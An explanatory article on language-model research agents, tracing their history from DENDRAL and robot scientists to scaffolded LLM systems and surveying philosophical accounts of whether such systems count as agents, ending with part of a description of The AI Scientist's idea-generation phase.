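# Automated research by language-model agents and whether such systems show agency

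## Research agents and two meanings of the word "agent"

A research agent is a computer system, built around a language model, that carries out research tasks over many steps. It can search the literature, propose a hypothesis, write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and draft a paper, often with little human help. Engineers call such a system an "agent". Philosophers have used the word for far longer to mean a being that acts, and they still disagree about what acting requires. Someone told that an agent has done a piece of science may therefore take this as a description of software or as a claim that the software is a being that acts.

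### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. After this initial training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, work through a problem in writing before answering, and write requests for tools in a fixed format. The model still only takes in and produces text (and, in many cases, images). By itself, it cannot open a file or start an experiment, and it keeps no memory from one exchange to the next.

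*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) divides a research agent into a base model, which chooses each token, and a scaffold. The scaffold is a second piece of software that writes the prompts, passes tool calls to the right program and keeps the cycle going until a stopping condition is met. Many engineers call it a "harness" instead, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM stands for large language model.

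*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the scaffold executes it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool call.

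Suppose a researcher has a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and hostile ones. It learned from 8,000 reviews and correctly sorts 91 per cent of another 2,000. The researcher asks a research agent whether that figure is sound.

1. The model's first output is a command to list the files and print the training script. The scaffold runs it and appends what comes back: a file of training reviews, a file of test reviews and forty lines of code.
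2. With this in the prompt, the model writes a command that searches for reviews present in both files. The search finds 400.
3. The next output contains a hypothesis, that the program has memorised those 400 and that the score is therefore too high, together with code to score the two groups separately. The result is 99 per cent on the 400 shared reviews and 89 per cent on the other 1,600.
4. Perhaps the 400 are just easy reviews. The model's text raises this possibility, and its tool call deletes them from the training file, retrains the program and tests it again. Both groups now score 89 per cent.
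5. The model writes a message to the researcher: the 91 per cent came partly from memorised reviews, and 89 per cent is the fairer figure. There is no tool call in it, so the scaffold stops.

The trace of such a run is the full record of the model's text, its tool calls and everything the tools returned. Most of the evidence about how research agents behave comes from traces, but Bolin's account shows that they have limits. Codex sends the model the entire history again at every step, so the prompt keeps growing, but the model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window). When the history passes a set length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version, and the model then works from that version even if someone has kept the complete record. Codex's history also includes the model's reasoning only as a readable summary beside an encrypted block, so a person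 reading the history does not see all of the text that preceded a tool call.

### From DENDRAL to language models

Programs that form scientific hypotheses are about sixty years old. In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a real scientific problem with which to study how hypotheses arise from data, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in medicine, suggested one from chemistry. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), written by four people who had worked on the project, describes the resulting program, also called DENDRAL. A mass spectrometer breaks a compound's molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses. DENDRAL had to infer the molecule's structure from those masses. It worked in three stages. First, a planning program used the data to list the substructures that the molecule must contain and those that it could not. A generator then enumerated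 every structure consistent with the lists, each exactly once. Finally, a testing program predicted each candidate's spectrum and compared it with the measured one.

Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum's *HEURISTIC DENDRAL* includes a run on the compound 3-octanone, whose formula, C₈H₁₆O, allows 698 chemically stable structures without rings. The planning stage alone cut these to three, including the correct one. A chemist could look up why any other structure had been excluded, because DENDRAL discarded candidates, as Lindsay and colleagues put it, "for reasons explicitly stated in the constraints--and only for those reasons".

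Ríos-García and colleagues judge present systems against DENDRAL. They write that DENDRAL showed its reasoning at every step and that agents built on language models do not. DENDRAL's builders were slightly more modest, saying that the program kept a trace of its reasoning steps but could not explain itself in conversation. They also concluded that helping chemists was a more realistic aim than doing their job.

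DENDRAL could reason about data but had no means of getting more. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes the systems that followed. In the 1980s a program named BACON rediscovered known laws by searching tables of measurements for constant ratios and products. In 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, apparently for the first time. King's own group later built two robot scientists, first Adam and then Eve. Adam worked on the genetics of yeast. It held competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, carried these out with laboratory robots and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis. King, Schuler Costa and colleagues, in *Automating Science*, call Adam the first machine to discover scientific knowledge autonomously. This is the builders' own assessment,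 but they did confirm Adam's conclusions with separate experiments by hand. Eve screened compounds for use against tropical diseases and found, among other things, that a compound known to act against cancer blocks an enzyme of a malaria parasite.

Eve's design became the pattern for self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm selects an experiment, robots perform it, and the algorithm uses the result to select the next one. Van Lier (2023) notes in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* that such a laboratory can run for days or weeks without anyone stepping in, mostly on routine work. It may search efficiently for a better catalyst, for example, without forming a hypothesis about why one catalyst beats another.

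In 2023 researchers began replacing the special-purpose reasoning programs with language models. Coscientist connected language models to web search, code execution and chemistry equipment, and in 2024 The AI Scientist took machine-learning research from an idea to a finished manuscript. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) defines such a system as one built on a language model and "given a goal and the tools to pursue it", and contrasts it with a chatbot, which answers queries. Mathematics suits these systems especially well because a computer can check many of the proofs. In February 2026 Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems within the week mathematicians had allowed.

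Adam's logic could express hypotheses about yeast genes and little else, whereas a language model can write a hypothesis in any field that people write about. King still judges that most of the new systems depend on people to set objectives and select data, and on existing tools. The move to language models also removed DENDRAL's guarantee that the stated reason for rejecting a structure was the rule that rejected it. A research agent's trace contains reasons too, often fluent ones, but they are more text from the same model, and nothing in the agent's design ensures that they produced the action that follows.

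### What engineers and philosophers mean by "agent"

The word "agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive, and in that basic sense, as *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) points out, anything that does anything is an agent. Engineers' loosest definition is somewhat narrower and covers anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. A thermostat qualifies because it reads the temperature and switches the heating. Van Duijn and colleagues also require that the system use feedback to adapt how it acts, which excludes an ordinary thermostat because its rule never changes. The agent in the film-review case meets this requirement if a longer prompt counts as adaptation, since the model's parameters stay fixed throughout the run. King starts from the textbook definition of AI as the study of agents that perceive their environments and act to maximize their chances of achieving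 their goals. Under that definition, a system that observes the world through experiments and builds models to explain it is an agent almost by definition.

In philosophy, an agent acts rather than merely having effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act. On the view the entry treats as standard, action depends on intention, and a movement is intentional because the agent's own mental states cause it. Rival accounts have weaker or different requirements. Several recent papers warn readers not to confuse the philosophical and technical usages. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) does so for software engineers, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes a graded notion of "agenticness" for technical use without addressing the philosophical question.

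According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat, a script and a model can all produce effects without agency in the stronger sense, which begins only "when action is organized around an aim". *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) is more permissive. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that although a thermostat has no literal beliefs or desires, describing it as if it had them can help people understand what it does.

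In research, the two meanings of "agent" differ over whether the system must itself aim to learn something. Van Lier borrows an analysis on which a person experiments on something only if they intervene on it, observe it, and do both in order to learn how it reacts. On van Lier's account, a technology plays an active role in science once it can intervene and observe by itself. Van Lier deliberately leaves out the aim of learning, because a system can be active in this way and still be, overall, somebody's instrument.

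In step four of the film-review case, the agent deleted 400 reviews, retrained the program and recorded the new score. It intervened and observed the result, which is enough for an engineer to call it an agent. The trace doesn't show whether it deleted the reviews in order to find out if they were merely easy ones. A sentence just before the command gives that purpose, and the consideration in it may have guided the choice. But the sentence and the command may both simply be what tends to come next in write-ups of this kind, in which case the same command would have followed whatever step three had found. An experimenter could make some headway by editing the result of step three and checking whether the command changes. Even if it changes just as a careful researcher would hope, a philosopher who thinks that acting for a reason requires beliefs and intentions will still want to know whether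 the system has any.

King and colleagues consider the objection that a robot scientist is not really doing science because it is not aware of doing it. They reply that by the same reasoning chess computers do not play chess, and that they know of no philosopher who has argued this. This works against the objection as they state it, since we credit machines with an activity without asking whether they are aware of it. It does not settle whether such machines are agents, because one can grant that a computer plays chess better than any human and still deny that it acts.

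Whether research agents are agents can't be usefully answered until someone specifies which observed behaviour would count as agency, in which domain, and by whose criterion. The domain matters because a system may show agency in machine-learning experiments but not elsewhere. The criterion matters because the same record of a system's actions can fully satisfy an engineer without changing a philosopher's view.

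Whether a research agent is really an agent matters in practice, because if one damages equipment or spreads a false result, someone has to decide who is responsible. Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems*, holds that to call something an agent is to say something about whether it is responsible for what it does, rather than to report a feature of the world that we discovered. In law and economics, by contrast, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. Research agents fit this definition fairly well, since they work on tasks that people give them, and it directs attention to the person who gave the task.

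Assigning credit is similarly difficult. King and colleagues say Adam's findings entered the scientific literature mainly because the human scientists working with it were already credible in their field. How much credit Adam deserves depends partly on whether anything it did counts as discovery.

Whether a research agent's answer can be trusted depends on how the agent reached it. Most tests of research agents record whether the task succeeded. Ríos-García and colleagues object that such scores do not show how or why it succeeded and do not predict what the agent will do on a new problem. On the film-review task, an agent that guessed 89 per cent and an agent that checked for memorised reviews would get the same mark, but a researcher who then gives the agent a different dataset needs to know which kind of agent it is.

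## What a system must do to count as an agent

Researchers who automate science routinely call their systems agents, and van Lier regards this as little more than a convention for now. Almost nobody credits these systems with the capacities that philosophers link to agency, such as setting goals or reasoning about what to do. Van Lier still wants to keep the word, for two reasons. The first is that builders are trying to make a system that can learn, judge and act for itself, and "instrument" doesn't describe that. The second is that people treat a thing according to what they take it to be. Nobody blames a dog for what it does, for example, but its owner expects certain behaviour from it and keeps it on a lead. The second reason is stronger, because a laboratory needs to know what to expect from the system it is running now, and the builders' hopes are weak evidence of what they have made.

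Van Lier also considers the objections that only living things can be agents, that agents must be capable of conscious reflection, and that they need a body. Van Lier finds none of these decisive, but an account of artificial agency must either meet each requirement or show that it is unnecessary.

### Experimenting by oneself

The analysis of experimenting that van Lier borrows comes from the philosopher Claus Beisbart. In full, a person A experiments on a system X only if

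1. A intervenes on X;
2. A observes X; and
3. A does both in order to find out how X behaves and how it reacts to the intervention.

In van Lier's terms, a technology plays a passive role when a scientist uses it to intervene or observe, as with a centrifuge or a microscope. The technology is passive even in a fully automated experiment, because the scientist decides the settings, the procedure and what to conclude. To play an active role, the technology must meet the first two conditions by itself.

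Van Lier applies this strictly. In a self-driving laboratory, the robots intervene and the algorithm at most observes, so the laboratory as a whole plays a more active role than the algorithm. Neural networks trained to correct errors in quantum computers are a clearer case. Outside disturbances, called noise, easily corrupt a quantum computer's units of information, and the networks detect and repair the errors while the computation is running. They both observe and intervene, although when van Lier wrote, they had done so only in simulation.

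In a research agent, the base model only produces text, so the system that intervenes on a dataset must be the model, scaffold and tools together.

A system can play an active role without meeting the third condition, the aim of learning, since even somebody's instrument can play one. Human technicians often do when they carry out experiments whose purpose is somebody else's. But intervening and observing, which are enough for an active role, are not enough to make a system an experimenter. An incubator's thermostat reads the temperature of a cell culture and changes it by itself, yet nobody would say that it is experimenting on the cells. Similarly, the error-correcting network repairs the quantum computer without needing to find out anything about it.

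Beisbart's conditions are still the closest thing to a test of agency within a domain. They apply to one domain at a time, so a system can satisfy them only for machine-learning programs, for example. A trace directly records the system's interventions and observations, but the aim of learning has to be inferred from its choice of experiments. A system with this aim should choose experiments whose results would distinguish between its remaining hypotheses, and should stop once the question is settled. King's robot scientist Adam chose its experiments in roughly this way, but it did so because its builders had written the rule, so such choices don't by themselves establish whether the aim belongs to the system or to its builders.

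### When something is "up to" the system

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define an agent more strictly, as a system that things can be "up to", a phrase they take from philosopher Helen Steward. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. They want a criterion that people and higher animals meet and that does not assume life or consciousness, and they base it on how an individual's past shapes what it does next.

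Their model has three factors. An agent's accessible history is what it has learned and achieved as an individual and can still draw on. Its adaptive repertoire is the set of ways it can deal with its surroundings, and the agent can enlarge this set. The external environment is everything that is not part of the agent. Together these factors influence the agent's actions and goals, which in turn change the factors. An agent starts with goals given by evolution or a designer and later develops others. For instance, a capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to get food by cracking things open with a stone, and may then try to crack open any object it finds.

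On this account, an agent's behaviour is partly predictable. Someone who knows what kind of agent it is can predict the range of things it is likely to do, but not which of them it will do, because that depends on a personal history that nobody else has followed in full.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil insist on a threshold for agency because they think crossing it changes a great deal. They say that we rely on machines but trust agents, and that a system with merely agent-like qualities should keep its fail-safes. Their own example of a cat is evidence against this, because the cat is an agent and its owner still stops leaving mugs on the table as a precaution. Whether to trust a system depends on what it tends to do, and knowing that it is an agent does not settle that.

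They concluded in 2024 that language models "are not agents yet", and judged the chemistry system Coscientist to be more a tool than an agent. Engineers prepared each type of system for a kind of task. Chatbots learned something from their conversations, but people still prescribed what the chatbots should learn and how. Coscientist had a fixed set of four modules, and its record returned to the starting state after each experiment, so it lacked both an adaptive repertoire and an accessible history.

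Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil found the missing history in a computer simulation of a small town, in which a language model controlled each inhabitant. The inhabitants kept a growing memory, summarised it from time to time and used it to revise their plans. When one of them gave out invitations to a Valentine's party, others changed their plans for that day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case that these characters are genuine agents within the simulation, although its creators had denied it. They propose combining such a memory with tools like Coscientist's and letting the system adapt the tools or write new ones.

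Verdicts like this date quickly, because engineers could add most of what Coscientist lacked. A research agent that carries notes from one project to the next and writes its own analysis programs has at least the outward form of a history and a repertoire. It is harder to show that an agent has formed new goals. The agent in the film-review case searched for reviews present in both files as a step towards answering the researcher's question. If, after several such projects, it began to look for duplicates in datasets that nobody had asked about, that would be better evidence of a goal that had grown out of its own history.

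### A profile instead of a verdict

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung places systems on five dimensions instead of drawing a single line between agents and everything else. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (a system's direct effect on the world), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). One system has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. If one is ahead on planning and the other on efficacy, they cannot be ranked overall.

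The idea of minimal goal-directedness comes from Dennett. One can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program. An opponent who knows neither can often predict the move by assuming that the computer wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance, and holds that a thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to someone who uses the strategy to explain and predict it. This can make agency look like just a useful way for an observer to describe a system. Dung replies that the patterns that make the strategy work are objective features of behaviour. A system has a goal, in this minimal sense, if it moves towards some state from many different situations and returns to it when something pushes it away. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but pocket calculators do not, because they don't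 keep moving towards any particular state.

A goal of a whole agent need not be a goal of the base model inside it. Dung suggests that accurate text prediction is the most useful goal to attribute to a sufficiently complex foundation language model. But for a research agent built on such a model, an observer may predict its behavior better by supposing that it is trying to establish whether a score is sound.

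A higher grade of goal-directedness depends on how the system selects its actions. In what psychologists call goal-directed control, it works out the expected value of each possible action a from the outcomes s that might follow:

EV(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · V(s)

Under goal-directed control, a system takes the action a with the highest total of P(s | a)V(s) across possible outcomes, where P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the system does a, and V(s) is how good that outcome would be. Under habitual control, it has learned a value for the action itself from past rewards and doesn't represent outcomes. The two can produce the same behavior until the value of an outcome changes. Psychologists therefore train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and watch whether the rat still presses. A researcher could try something similar by telling a research agent, halfway through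 a project, that accuracy no longer matters because the test labels are wrong. An agent under goal-directed control should then stop tuning the program for accuracy.

Dung's other dimensions also have lower and higher grades. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting on its own, and highly autonomous if its behaviour also depends more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Dung writes that ChatGPT is not even minimally autonomous, because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt. Research agents are harder to classify because a person starts them, but the scaffold then calls the model repeatedly, perhaps for days. Whether the system is acting on its own depends on whether the scaffold is part of it.

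A system has no efficacy when it only gives information to a person who then acts, low efficacy when it acts under supervision, and high efficacy when it changes the physical world without help. Dung counts effects in a virtual environment as low efficacy. This ranks a machine-learning agent below a chemistry robot even if the agent's programs change what a whole field believes, which seems to give too much weight to physical effects. Efficacy is also not essential to agency, since Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by eye movements, remains an agent despite having very little efficacy.

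To plan, a system must have learned to seek something because it makes a later success possible. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.

Acting for reasons is the most demanding dimension. Dung requires the system to have beliefs, meaning states that carry information, respond to new evidence, and combine freely with one another and with different motives. The system must also be able to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them. For example, a person who plans to take an umbrella because rain is forecast can ask whether the forecast is reliable, and leave the umbrella at home if it isn't. Dung presents these abilities as jointly sufficient for acting for reasons, and leaves open whether a simpler creature could have reasons of its own in some other way.

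Minimal goal-directedness is central to the profile because, Dung argues, the other abilities would serve no goal without it, as with a robot that moves entirely at random. Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out of the dimensions, because if judgements about agency depended on judgements about consciousness, they would be just as contestable.

#### Learning what actions are good for

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) distinguishes agents from non-agents by how they learned. In supervised learning, a system learns to match its outputs to correct examples. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards, which may arrive only after a long series of actions. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to inputs, which satisfies the philosopher Fred Dretske's criterion of agency. But Butlin counts only reinforcement learners as agents, because their training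 is sensitive to whether an output is useful for something later.

This distinction applies to the stages of a research agent's training. The base model first learns to predict the next token, and this training takes no account of what the token might later bring about. Developers often then train the model with rewards for solving whole problems. On Butlin's criterion, this second stage is the one that could make it an agent. How much of the resulting behaviour comes from that stage depends on the particular model.

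Butlin has also argued that reinforcement learners act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to look ahead. Such systems represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung objects that this is only goal-directed control again. The human brain constantly calculates the consequences of movements in processes that the person can neither experience nor reflect on, and nobody calls the results that person's reasons. The disagreement is partly about how demanding the definition of "reason" should be. It matters in practice for a research agent, because a system could look ahead without being able to criticise its own grounds.

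*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that agency has one essential property, the ability to make counterfactual models of what one's actions would bring about. Both natural and artificial systems could have this property. This criterion is easier to apply than Dung's profile but less informative, since two systems that meet it may differ in everything else that Dung wants to describe.

#### Agency as inquiry

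In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton also favour a profile. Their version, updated in July 2026, gives more weight to learning and has seven capacities. An agent represents its surroundings, its own state and its possible behaviours; has goals; expects better or worse results from each behaviour; chooses on that basis; plans and monitors what it does; learns when results differ from expectations; and does all this more or less without outside control. The capacities matter because they work together. A sponge larva, which cannot plan but can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, has a low profile, while a grain of sand drifting along the same path has none.

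Chai and Railton hold that "inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry". Anyone who acts on an expectation may find that it was wrong, so every action is also a small experiment on the world. This partly supplies Beisbart's missing condition, since a system can learn from a surprise without setting out to learn, and one can check whether a surprising result changed its later choices. It does so only partly because people who burn their fingers on a pan learn something without having experimented on it.

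Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the end goals of AI systems, leaving the systems free to form only sub-goals and plans. They do not think this disqualifies the systems as agents, but it does limit them, since natural agents revise their ends as well as their means.

The main objection to all such profiles is that they count too many things as agents. If bacteria and chess programs are agents, learning that a research system is one tells us almost nothing. Dung would agree, and answer that the profile provides the information. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think profiles miss something real, because having several agent-like qualities is categorically different from being an agent. But they do not show that any decision about a system requires a yes-or-no answer about agency once its profile is known.

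### Reasons for doubt

#### Agents make themselves

The most radical doubts come from philosophers who start from living things. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, take a bacterium swimming towards sugar as their model. Its metabolism continually produces the bacterium's parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. This makes some things good for it and others bad, since sugar keeps the process going and poison stops it. The bacterium also regulates its own exchange with the environment by swimming. They draw three conditions from this example. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself as an individual (individuality), its norms must arise from that process (normativity), and it must be the source of its dealings with the environment (interactional asymmetry). When a nurse looks after a hospital patient, the patient meets the first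 two conditions but not the third, because the nurse is the one acting.

This is a much stricter sense of autonomy than working without human direction. They argue that a language model lacks it because people build and maintain the system, its standards of success come from a training procedure outside it, and it responds only when prompted. On norms, they observe that a language model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but does not find them on its own. Because it learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, its output has the structure of purposeful action, but in their view there is no purpose behind it.

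They concede that the software added to turn a model into an "agent" strengthens the case for agency. A model that writes a plan, stores notes and feeds its own output back to itself is less passive than one that answers a single question. The observation about mistakes needs care when applied to research agents. If a program crashes and the agent repairs it, no person has pointed out the error, but the error message has entered the prompt. Finding a mistake that produced no error message would be better evidence.

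Dung argues against starting from biology, because agency could have different origins and materials. Denying this in advance would mean that a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a human being was not an agent, which Dung finds implausible. A definition that excludes every machine also can't describe how machines differ. Barandiaran and Almendros, however, need not exclude machines in advance. They allow that a self-sustaining network of habits, and not only a metabolism, can make an individual, and an artificial system might one day have such a network. Their disagreement with Dung is over whether an account of agency's usefulness for comparing machines is a reason to believe it. They admit that it is hard to deny that language models are agents on a rival theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists in drawing inferences from representations. Gardner and Baulin (2025),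 in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, side with the biological view. They propose the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, at present arguably only organisms, and "agentic" for those that give the impression of agency.

#### Is there one agent there at all?

To judge whether something is an agent, one must first be able to identify it. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that agents built on language models are hard to identify under any criterion of agency. An observer should be able to distinguish an agent from its surroundings, follow it through a run, recognise it in another run, and describe it without contradiction. They name four properties of language models that make this difficult. The model keeps no record from one call to the next. It samples its output from a probability distribution,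 so the same prompt can lead to contradictory answers. Small changes in wording can have large effects. The model also receives all its information as language, which may leave things out or describe them wrongly.

In their view, scaffolds reduce these problems but do not remove them. A memory file only adds text to the prompt, and the model's next output may contradict it. A plan is also text, and a single contradictory token can disrupt it. If two research agents run on the same base model and share half their notes, it is unclear whether they are two agents or one system.

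One objection is that people change their minds and companies change their policies without ceasing to be agents. Perrier and Bennett answer that a person persists however others describe them, and a company persists through stable legal practices. The company example is awkward for them because it shows that an agent's identity can rest on records and procedures outside any single mind, and a scaffold provides both. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains his agency through notes and photographs. The comparison suggests that something can be an agent even if its memory is external, though it does not prove that external memory can make an agent out of something that never was one.

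The dependence on language matters more in some fields than in others. A written description of a chemical reaction may omit a colour that would have alerted a chemist to a problem. In machine-learning research, the code, logs and scores are already text, so the system has much more direct access to what it studies.

Perrier and Bennett count unpredictability against agency, whereas van Lier and Muñoz-Gil expect an agent to be somewhat unpredictable. They mean different kinds of unpredictability. To tell the two apart, one can start a research agent many times from identical notes, and then many times from the notes of different past projects. If the runs vary just as much in both cases, the variation is noise. If they vary systematically with the notes, the agent's past is affecting what it does, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require. Perrier and Bennett say that how far the four properties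 undermine agency is largely an empirical question, and they call for measurements before and after a system goes into use.

#### Agency as something people grant

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to the other accounts' assumption that agency belongs to an individual. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they treat it as a status that people give one another in particular situations and that brings accountability with it. In some languages the grammar marks "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", which can give anthropologists clues about whom speakers treat as an agent, and when. They also quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who says agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". If this is right, we can't determine whether a system is an agent by applying either the threshold or the profile to the system alone.

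They propose some questions for users. Would you blame an agent for its failure, when the model will learn nothing from it? Is it answerable for what it did, or does it just produce an explanation on request? Would you give it a present and expect one in return? To the extent that these ideas sound absurd, they argue, the system is not an agent in the relational sense. They add that a company may want to persuade the public that its product is an agent in the hope that the product will be blamed.

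Barandiaran and Almendros reject leaving the question of whether a system is an agent to social convention. If people stopped holding a research agent answerable, it would still choose experiments in the same way, and that behaviour would still need explaining. Dung also sets aside the study of when people attribute agency, because superficial features such as physical appearance sway them. These views differ less from Timaite and Castelle's than they seem to, because Timaite and Castelle's analysis includes flexibility, such as control over behaviour and anticipation of its effects, as well as accountability. Flexibility comes in degrees, but they add that no degree of it settles who must answer for a result. A laboratory therefore cannot determine responsibility from a trace of the system's actions.

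### Agency in one field only

A system may meet many of these criteria when it works on machine-learning experiments, without anyone knowing whether it would meet them elsewhere. One might call such a system an agent within that domain, or a very good tool.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm defines four levels of domain-specific agency. A system at the lowest level pursues goals on the basis of representations. At the second level, rules or principles also regulate how it pursues them. The third adds a supervisor who can stop the system or take over. A system at the highest level can understand criticism of what it did and can defend its conduct or change it. Nyholm had in mind machines that might injure people, so his levels lead up to responsibility. Van Lier adapts the scheme to research by describing four levels of scientist: one that is still learning the regularities of its surroundings,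 one that has built up hypotheses, one that compares its work with that of others, and one whose contributions the field accepts. In 2023 van Lier placed most automated systems between the first two of these. The highest level depends on other people's acceptance, so this scheme also ends close to Timaite and Castelle's view.

The argument for calling these systems tools is strongest for self-driving laboratories. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, points out that these laboratories generate hypotheses and design experiments independently, but within a narrow scope and often by a method fixed beforehand. One could call this autonomy or, equally, a higher level of automation in which the machine does the scientist's routine work as well as the technician's. Van Lier does not choose between the two descriptions.

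Narrowness alone can't make something a tool, because agency seems to depend on how much freedom a system has within its domain, not on the domain's size. Steward, whose account van Lier and Muñoz-Gil build on, holds that every animal acts within a framework that limits its real options, sometimes very tightly. Chai and Railton call the Go program AlphaGo a specialist agent. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found moves that no person had taught it. Its developers reported that it improved as they removed human input. AlphaZero's domain was tiny, but very little of its method was fixed. A self-driving laboratory may work on something far more consequential and have much less freedom.

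Acting for reasons is harder to confine to a narrow domain. On Dung's account, a system acts for reasons only if its beliefs can combine with other beliefs and with different motives. Suppose a system deletes duplicate reviews because they inflate a score. The same belief should make it suspicious of a rival's score, and should lead it to keep the duplicates if its task were to get the highest score by any means. A belief that affects only one routine looks more like a trigger than a reason. But a field such as machine learning has plenty of variety, so a system could recombine its beliefs across hundreds of experiments without ever dealing with anything outside the field, as many people do at work.

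The rules of Go define the game's limits for AlphaZero, whereas a research agent's base model was trained on text about every subject, and the agent's tools and permissions limit it to one. If the agent reasons well about contaminated data in machine learning but ignores the same fault in a medical trial, the cause is unlikely to be a lack of information. The failure would count against the claim that it had a reason in the first case, since its words there may only have followed the usual style of machine-learning reports. So evidence from other domains may bear on a claim about the system in one domain, even though the claim does not cover them.

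Something can be both a tool and an agent. A laboratory technician, for example, can be an instrument of someone else's project and still be an agent throughout. Calling something a tool describes how people use it, while most criteria of agency concern how it works. The relational view is the exception, and it also allows agency to be limited to a particular field. Timaite and Castelle note that California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate within set bounds. A university could similarly license a research agent for one kind of experiment and make a named person answerable for the rest.

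### What to look for in a research agent

Each criterion implies something to look for when a research agent is at work. Sometimes one need only read a trace, while other cases require experimenting on the agent or looking at how people treat it.

| Criterion | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening and observing | The agent changes the data or code, runs the experiment and reads the result itself | A person makes the change or selects which results it sees |
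| Aim of learning | It picks the experiment that would separate its remaining hypotheses, and stops when the question is settled | It runs the same series of tests whatever the earlier results were |
| Accessible history | Lessons from one project alter how it begins the next | Replacing its notes with another project's makes no difference |
| Adaptive repertoire | It writes a new tool and uses it again for another purpose | It uses only the tools supplied, in the ways described to it |
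| New goals | It takes up a question that arose from its own work and that the task did not require | Everything it does is a step in the assigned task |
| Goal-directedness | It gets round obstacles to a goal, and changes course when the goal loses its value | It keeps raising a score after learning that the score is meaningless |
| Autonomy | It keeps working and adapts to what it learns, without direction | It stalls or drifts unless a person steers it |
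| Effect on the world | Its experiments run and have results without a person to carry them out | It only gives advice, on which a person acts |
| Long-term planning | It accepts an early cost, such as building a better test, for a later gain | It takes whichever step improves the result at once |
| Modelling its own actions | It predicts what different experiments would show, and its choice follows the predictions | Its predictions and its choices vary independently |
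| Learning from surprise | An unexpected result changes its expectations and its later experiments | It notes the surprise and carries on as before |
| Acting for reasons | Its action changes when the stated reason no longer holds, and it can criticise that reason | The same action follows whatever the evidence |
| Self-production and its own norms | It maintains itself, and its standards of success arise from doing so | People keep it running, and its standards come from training and the task |
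| Stable identity | It reaches the same conclusions in repeated runs and under rewording | Its conclusions change with chance or phrasing |
| Accountability | Colleagues hold it answerable, and it defends or corrects its work | They turn to the developer or the operator |

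## How research agents take a project from idea to result

The published description of The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, shows which choices its language models make in each phase and which the scaffold fixes in advance. This distinction matters if planning is a criterion of agency, because a system that follows steps its programmers wrote has not planned those steps, even if the result is good.

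*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of an automated research system. One modifies a program that people have written, such as code that trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The other, called "template-free", writes its own code from scratch and uses several base models instead of one. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and OpenAI's GPT-4o looks at the figures. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026.

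### Ideas and the novelty check

A person chooses the research area. The scaffold then prompts the model to behave like an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". The model generates a batch of ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis, a plan of experiments, and scores out of ten for how interesting, novel and feasible it is. The scaffold stores these in an archive and prompts the model for another batch that varies or extends the archived ideas. The design comes from evolutionary algorithms, with the language model supplying the mutations. In the template-free version, each idea looks more like the abstract of a paper, with a problem, a proposed method and expected results.

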